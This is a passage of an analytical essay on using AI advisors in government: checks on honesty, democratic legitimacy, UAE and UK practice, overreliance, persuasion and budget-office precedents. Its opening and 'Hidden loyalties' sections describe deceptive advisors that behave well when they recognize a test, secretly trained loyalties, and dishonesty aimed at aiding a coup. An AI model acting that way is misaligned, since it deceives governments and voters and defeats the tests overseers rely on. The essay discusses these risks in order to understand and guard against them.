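Tests of behaviour, by contrast, can find honest mistakes but may miss deception. An advisor that is merely wrong will be wrong in tests too, but a deceptive one could behave well whenever it recognized a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones to tell apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This shows that models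 can often recognize tests, but not that they exploit this to deceive anyone.

A deceptive advisor wouldn't need this skill for long-range advice. It could tell from the date alone that nobody can score an answer about 2076 for decades. It could build an excellent record by being honest about next year's unemployment, and lie only about the distant future.

Shulman suggests testing whether rules of reasoning can prevent deception. Researchers would write a short list of rules, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether the conclusion would be the same if the political parties swapped places. They would measure how much each rule improved accuracy on questions with known answers. Then they would train an AI to deceive them while obeying every rule. If it kept failing, people could have more confidence in arguments that followed the rules, even when they couldn't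 check the conclusions. The list has to be short because a long one could have the answers built into it. The main weakness is that a more capable advisor might find a deception that the test AI missed.

| Check | Honest mistakes | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term record | Catches those that show up early | Misses lies about the distant future |
| Backtest | Catches those that past events would expose | Misses an advisor that recognizes the test |
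| Consistency | Catches contradictions only | Misses a lie that fits the other answers |
| Debate | Catches what the opponent notices and the judge can verify | The same, if the opponent has a reason to expose it |
| Rival advisors | Catches mistakes that the rivals don't share | Catches a lie unless the rivals tell the same one |
| Written reasoning | Often shows where the error came in | Catches only what the model writes down |
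| Internal probe | Misses them, because the model represents the claim as true | Can catch it, with false alarms |

An honest mistake that every advisor makes could pass nearly all of these checks. Suppose all the world's AI systems learned from the same economics literature, and it underestimates how long coal towns take to recover from a closure. Their forecasts would be consistent, the debaters would agree on the point, rival parties' systems would confirm it, and a probe would correctly detect no lying. A backtest might reveal the error if there were good records of earlier closures. Otherwise, people would first notice it when employment in the towns fell short of the forecasts, and only if someone had made the advisors predict employment there after five years as well as after fifty.

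## What happens to government when it relies on AI advice

Many philosophers would say that an AI advisor had no right to decide what a country does, even if it passed every available check and answered factual questions better than any minister. Supporters can reply that the advisor decides nothing, because ministers are free to ignore it. But in practice ministers may find it hard to ignore, and years of reliance could leave the people who are supposed to judge the advice less able to do so.

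### Knowing better and being in charge

Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund breaks the case for it into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third, asking the expert "what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know that a patient should stop smoking, but she has no right to confiscate his cigarettes.

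He holds that nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A test of political knowledge wouldn't settle who they are, because those who passed might share an unnoticed bias. An AI with an excellent forecasting record would face the same objection. A religious party could accept that the AI predicts unemployment very well and still deny that it knows how to weigh jobs against a shared day of rest.

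Estlund's defence of democracy rests on more than fairness, since tossing a coin would be fair too. He thinks democracy does better than chance at finding good policies, and better than any other arrangement that everyone could reasonably accept. An advisor that helped voters and ministers reason well would therefore strengthen a democracy's authority, provided it left them in charge.

Jason Brennan disagrees. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he treats political systems as tools and would choose whichever produces the best results. He argues that nobody should go to prison because a jury ignored the evidence, and that an ignorant electorate also imposes its decisions on people by force. One scheme he discusses would record what voters want, along with their backgrounds and their scores on a test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate what the same public would want if it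 were well informed. An AI could easily do this, and a government that acted on the result would be following an estimate of public opinion instead of a vote.

If an AI reliably governed better than elected politicians, Brennan's reasoning would strongly support giving it power. But the argument depends on evidence of better results, and nobody has that evidence for the effects of an AI's decisions decades later. Even someone who agrees with Brennan therefore has little reason to hand over long-term decisions now.

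In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that a decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it, however good its results. If a government took a farmer's land for a reservoir because of a calculation with a million steps, neither she, her lawyer, nor her member of parliament could dispute the calculation. Danaher considers several ways to help people follow such decisions, including human reviewers, but doubts that they would be enough.

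Most people already obey laws based on science they don't understand, such as limits on pollutants in drinking water. But some people do understand that science, and a company or campaign group can hire them to challenge it. If a law were based on a superintelligent advisor's reasoning, only another AI might understand it well enough to challenge it.

How a government decides also matters for a practical reason. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that citizens more readily accept outcomes they dislike when they think the process was fair and inclusive. The paper proposes using AI to help citizens deliberate, for example by translating and summarizing thousands of contributions, while keeping it at arm's length from formal decisions. This could let far more people take part than in citizens' assemblies, which usually have only 50 to 200 members.

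### How free a minister is to refuse

Shulman counts on pressure from voters to make leaders heed good advice, but that pressure would also make an AI's advice hard to refuse. Estlund's question about what entitles an expert to rule may therefore still apply to an AI advisor, even though the minister has the final say.

Suppose that an advisor is right on 90% of yes-or-no factual questions and a minister on 70%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the advisor will be right in 79% of those disagreements. If the advisor's accuracy rises to 99%, that figure rises to 98%. The minister can still legally overrule the advisor on the facts, but unless she has special information, she will nearly always be wrong when she does, and the opposition will be able to prove that she was.

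Britain has seen something like this with a human advisor, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the effects of government budgets but has no power over taxes. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Government bond prices fell sharply, the Bank of England had to intervene, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. The missing forecast was only one cause of the fall in bond prices, since the tax cuts also alarmed investors. But in 2024 Parliament passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any very large package of tax or spending measures.

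This kind of pressure is healthy when the advice is purely factual, because a minister shouldn't be free to pretend that a tax cut costs nothing. It is a problem when the advice is a recommendation. A minister who accepts every forecast about a carbon tax, but rejects the tax because of what it would do to coal towns, has made a value judgment that is hers to make. If the headline is "Minister defies AI", few voters will notice that she accepted the forecasts. An advisor that published forecasts without recommending anything would leave her freer to make that judgment.

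### What governments have announced and what they do

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal place in government. In June 2025, its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. The system would also join the boards of federal bodies and government companies, analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice.

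In April 2026 the UAE government added "Artificial Intelligence" to the name of the ministerial council that reviews policies for the cabinet. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* links the change to a plan to move half of government operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

The UAE cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September 2026. A report by the state news agency WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), describes 32 specialised AI advisors that use an approved set of sources to assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and recommend what to do. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), the system will also link new topics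 to relevant past cabinet decisions. At the same meeting the cabinet approved a way of issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, which brings the system closer to carrying out policy.

These announcements describe what the system is for, but they give no example of a proposal that ministers changed on its advice and no figure for how often they follow it. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), specialists from a national training programme insist that the system won't replace ministers' judgment. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, calls for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. The UAE is also a poor test of Shulman's argument, because its voters don't choose the government and so can't punish ministers for ignoring the advisor.

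British officials have made fewer announcements but seem to use AI in more of their daily work. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that officials use it to draft emails, summarize ministers' briefings and compose speeches for the House of Commons, and that the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. He also reports that an act of parliament contains text written by a language model, and that the Treasury's 2025 Spending Review used AI to analyse departments' funding bids. Most of the people he interviewed asked for anonymity, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

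Tech.eu reports, citing a freedom-of-information request, that the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots in their official work since taking office in September 2025. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. Ministers who avoid chatbots can still receive AI advice without knowing it, because a briefing that an official has summarized with a language model looks like any other.

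| Use | What AI reportedly does | Public evidence that it changed a policy |
|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Assesses proposals and recommends action | No published example |
| UK Spending Review, 2025 | Analysed departments' bids | The effect on any budget is unknown |
| UK act of parliament | Wrote some of the text | It changed the wording, but perhaps not the policy |
| UK consultation on water | Sped up analysis of over 50,000 responses | The effect on the recommendations is unknown |
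| Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT | Answered questions about policy | No published example |

The water consultation used Consult, a government tool that sorts the public's responses. If Consult grouped complaints about river pollution with complaints about bills, a minister could misunderstand what people were angry about. This kind of influence is harder to trace than a recommendation, and it can affect a decision without anyone choosing to accept it.

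### Trusting too much, or only when convenient

Officials can check AI advice only if they are willing to disagree with it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this on 758 management consultants. One task asked which of a company's brands had the most potential, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Consultants answered correctly 84% of the time without AI, and 19 percentage points less often with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, it made consultants faster and improved their work, so never using AI would have meant losing those benefits.

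Doctors have used advice from software for longer than governments have. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of such software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Research on government decisions gives more cause for concern about selective trust in advice than about automatic trust in algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In none of them did participants defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a machine or a person. This pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal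 in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to detect benefit fraud, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful.

These experiments used fairly simple predictions. A language model makes selective use easier, because an official can rephrase a question until the answer suits the minister and then cite only that answer. This would make it especially easy to pass off a political choice as a technical result. A ministry could prevent much of this by keeping every question and answer and letting the opposition or an auditor inspect them.

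### Fading skills

Officials who rarely write forecasts may lose the ability to spot bad ones. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, warn that this can happen to institutions as well as individuals. If a finance ministry stops hiring junior economists because an AI does their work, fifteen years later it will have no senior economists to question the AI.

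There is little direct evidence on whether policy staff lose skills when they rely on AI, but there is some evidence on doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the specialists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% a few months after. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients. If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors' skills declined within months.

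A ministry could lose skill without noticing for much longer than doctors could, because doctors can compare detection rates from year to year, but nobody counts the flaws that policy analysts miss.

### Dependence on the supplier

Once a government has built its work around a model, the supplier can raise the price or change how the model behaves. Fourie and colleagues note that AI tools are often switched on by default, under terms that can change without notice, so officials may depend on them without having chosen to. Dunn's main worry is that Britain's AI products run on models from the United States and China. Someone who had worked at the highest level on the government's use of AI took seriously his concern that these models might reflect their owners' politics.

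A foreign government can also pressure the supplier. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. A ministry can change its email provider in a few months, but it would take much longer to replace an advisor that had helped design a tax system nobody else fully understood.

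The UAE cabinet has set a target of keeping at least 90% of its agentic AI systems within secure government infrastructure, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This protects secrets and makes it harder for anyone to switch the systems off, but a model slanted by its training will give slanted advice wherever it runs. Few countries can afford to train a leading model themselves, so most will have to choose whose influence to accept.

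### An advisor that wins arguments

A minister's freedom to refuse also depends on whether she can resist a good argument for a bad policy. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) wrote that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. In June, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reported stronger results from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than human experts, who included professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

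The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. This fits two large sets of earlier experiments, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which facts and evidence accounted for most of the persuasion. The paper also describes mixed findings on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps.

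Facts are a better reason to change one's mind than flattery, but a minister with ten minutes can't check forty factual claims. In a 2025 study of almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer that rewarded an advisor whenever ministers adopted its proposals could therefore make it more convincing and less reliable.

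The experiments used text conversations with members of the public, not with officials who know a subject well and can consult colleagues. A ministry could recreate the condition in which the experts did about as well as the AI by limiting the advisor to two pages and giving officials a week to respond.

### Hidden loyalties

A persuasive advisor is more dangerous if it secretly works for someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone with access to a model's training, such as a company executive or a foreign spy, could give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in nearly every conversation. If it also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so one act of sabotage could affect every later advisor.

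An AI advisor can't command troops, but it could help prepare a coup by being dishonest only a few times. For example, it could recommend a pliable general for promotion or play down the warning signs.

Nobody has found such a loyalty in a deployed government system, but hidden aims can be trained into models, and auditors can sometimes find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. A government that rents its advisor over the internet has the same limited access as the fourth team.

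A leader could also openly make an advisor loyal to himself. Davidson and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, because would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse, and loyal AI could replace them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman makes the same point about soldiers and police. He wants rival factions to audit such systems jointly and a supermajority to approve the rules they follow, much as both American parties have seats on the commission that oversees campaign finance. He concedes that this would take a lot of foresight and political agreement.

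### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of government even if every advisor were loyal. States have served their citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does most of the work, a state can collect its revenue from the companies that own the AI, and citizens who strike or refuse to cooperate have much less effect. Some oil states are a milder example, because a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers.

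A government can come to rely on AI without anyone intending it, because each step is sensible by itself. A ministry that lets an AI draft its rules finishes sooner, and when neighbouring countries do the same, a government that insists on slow human deliberation falls behind. The changes also reinforce one another, because a richer AI industry can pay for more lobbying, and the rules it obtains make it richer still.

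The argument is mostly theoretical, and it is weakest on voting. Citizens who contributed nothing to the economy could still elect a government that looked after them, as pensioners do now. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting has worked alongside other kinds of influence, and that nobody knows how well it works alone. An honest advisor could help by warning people that they were losing influence while they still had enough to respond.

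### One advisor's mistakes for decades

Human advisors disagree, retire and die, which gives new ideas a chance, but a single AI could advise every ministry for thirty years. If it undervalued clean air, the error would affect transport, housing and energy policy, and no department would have a reason to notice. Linking each proposal to earlier cabinet decisions, as the UAE's system does, should make a government more consistent, but it could also make an old mistake look like an established principle. Laws that pass narrowly tend to survive for generations, so even a short period of bad advice could have lasting effects.

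A government might also lock in its values deliberately. Shulman describes a ruling party that scores officials on loyalty and uses AI to push the scores as high as possible. Officials who sincerely believed the party line would score highest, become the next leaders and set the next targets. He contrasts this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. Under an AI that maximized loyalty, someone like Gorbachev would probably never have risen that far.

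Shulman thinks there may be little anyone can do about a regime determined to delude itself. Countries with leading models could refuse to supply it with propaganda systems, but that doesn't work once capable models are free to download. He is more hopeful about warning leaders who would not want to end up believing their own propaganda.

### The price of ignoring good advice

Every protection against bad advice also gives officials more chances to reject good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult diagnoses. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored around 90%, so the doctors who could consult it had good advice available but made little use of it.

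Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people were less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. A government might similarly lose trust in an AI advisor for years after it wrongly predicted one recession, even if human economists had been wrong about three.

If Shulman is roughly right that better advice could have prevented much of the damage from COVID-19, a country that refused all AI advice to protect its democracy could lose many lives as a result. Officials therefore need to know when to trust the advisor more than they need a general distrust of it. The accuracy of its past forecasts can help them decide whether to trust its forecast of next year's unemployment, but not its forecast of a policy's effects in 2076, where deferring to it would be much harder to justify.

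### Voting on goals and leaving the forecasts to others

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a strict division of labour called futarchy, which he sums up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies. For a proposed carbon tax, it would work like this:

1. Traders buy and sell an asset whose value depends on national welfare some years later.
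2. One market counts only if the government adopts the tax, and another counts only if it doesn't. All bets in the market that doesn't count are cancelled.
3. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the tax becomes law.

AI forecasters could trade in these markets or replace them. Elected politicians would still choose the goals, which answers part of Estlund's objection. Rival traders would profit by correcting one another's mistakes, so nobody would have to trust any one company's AI.

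However, the prices are conditional forecasts, so they can make a useful policy look harmful, as with the job subsidy that governments adopt mostly in recessions. The problem shrinks if traders know everything the decision-makers know. Deciding some cases by lottery would also help, but few voters would accept this for an important law.

The welfare measure is a bigger difficulty, because an AI that searched thousands of policies would find the ones that sacrificed whatever the politicians had left out of it. People also often discover what they value by looking at particular cases. A parliament might give coal towns a small weight in the abstract and then be horrified by the policy that followed. It would be safer for parliament to set the goals, let others forecast how far each option would achieve them, and still vote on the policy itself.

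Chile does something similar with its budget. The government sets a target for the budget balance after adjusting for the ups and downs of the economy and the copper price. Panels of outside experts estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's normal output, and these estimates determine how much the government can spend under the target. In a 2011 paper on official budget forecasts in 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile had avoided this bias, which he credited to the panels.

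### What budget offices show

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the closest human precedent for an AI policy advisor. Congress created it in 1974 to estimate what bills would cost. It serves both parties and makes no policy recommendations. Other countries have since set up similar bodies, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR).

The CBO's record shows that an advisor can be influential without any authority. In 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Opponents cited the figure repeatedly, and the Senate failed to pass its own versions of the bill, though nobody can say how many votes the estimate changed.

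Congress has also gotten around the CBO's estimates. In 2025 the office estimated that a tax and spending bill would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans instead compared the bill with a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, which removed most of the estimated cost, and the bill became law. So Shulman may be too confident that politicians will suffer for ignoring a trusted forecast.

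Politicians also write bills to suit the CBO's methods. The 2010 health reform included an insurance scheme for long-term care in which people would pay premiums for five years before they could claim. The CBO's estimates covered ten years, so the scheme appeared to save about $70 billion. The CBO warned that the scheme would lose money in later decades, and the government abandoned it in 2011. An AI advisor that forecast a full century might prevent this trick, but people would use AI to look for weaknesses in its methods too.

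The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts can be very wrong even when its methods are sound. In January 2001 it projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, but the government ran deficits totalling about $6 trillion. Most of the gap came from laws that Congress passed later. The office's projections are conditional on existing law staying the same, but many people had read them as predictions.

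A superintelligent advisor would lack several things that keep the CBO trustworthy. Outside economists can follow the CBO's reasoning and repeat its calculations. Its director has to answer questions from both parties, and either house of Congress can remove him. The CBO belongs to Congress, while a private company would probably own the AI. Most CBO estimates cover only ten years and a narrow subject, so people discover its mistakes while they still remember who made them. So although the CBO is good evidence that politicians can tolerate an independent forecaster, it is weak evidence that they could control one far more capable than themselves.

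### Keeping the power to refuse

A government that used advisors from several suppliers would depend less on any one of them, and a hidden loyalty in one system would be easier to notice if the others disagreed with it. This would help less with honest mistakes, because different systems tend to make the same ones. The government would also need someone who can judge between the advisors when they disagree.

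Publishing the reasons for a decision partly answers Danaher's objection, because a farmer who can read why she is losing her land can contest the decision. It also lets outsiders find errors that officials missed. But a superintelligent advisor could give persuasive but incomplete reasons, so a government should also publish the data and the rejected options. Fourie and colleagues propose that a named person be accountable for every decision that a language model contributed to, and that disclosure be fuller when the model affects the substance of a policy than when it corrects grammar.

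A named person can answer for a decision only if she understands it. Fourie and colleagues therefore want institutions to remain able to do the work without the model. Airlines have faced the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American regulator urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. A finance ministry could have its economists write their own forecast before they see the AI's, and could run one budget exercise a year without it. This takes staff time and money, so a government cutting its spending will be tempted to stop. It is still worth doing, because all the other safeguards depend on people who can recognize a bad answer.

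Expiry dates would limit the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. A government could let the advisor's contract lapse every few years unless parliament renewed it, and forbid the advisor to give advice on its own renewal. Laws that rest on long-range forecasts could also expire unless parliament renewed them.

However, expiry dates are a weaker safeguard than they seem. The US Congress set the 2001 tax cuts to expire within ten years, then extended them and made most of them permanent in 2013, because by then millions of people would have noticed the loss. Lawmakers are more likely to judge a renewal on its merits if an independent auditor first publishes the advisor's predictions alongside the actual results. For a law that closes coal mines, the audit would include how many people in the mining towns the advisor expected to have found new jobs by then, and how many had.
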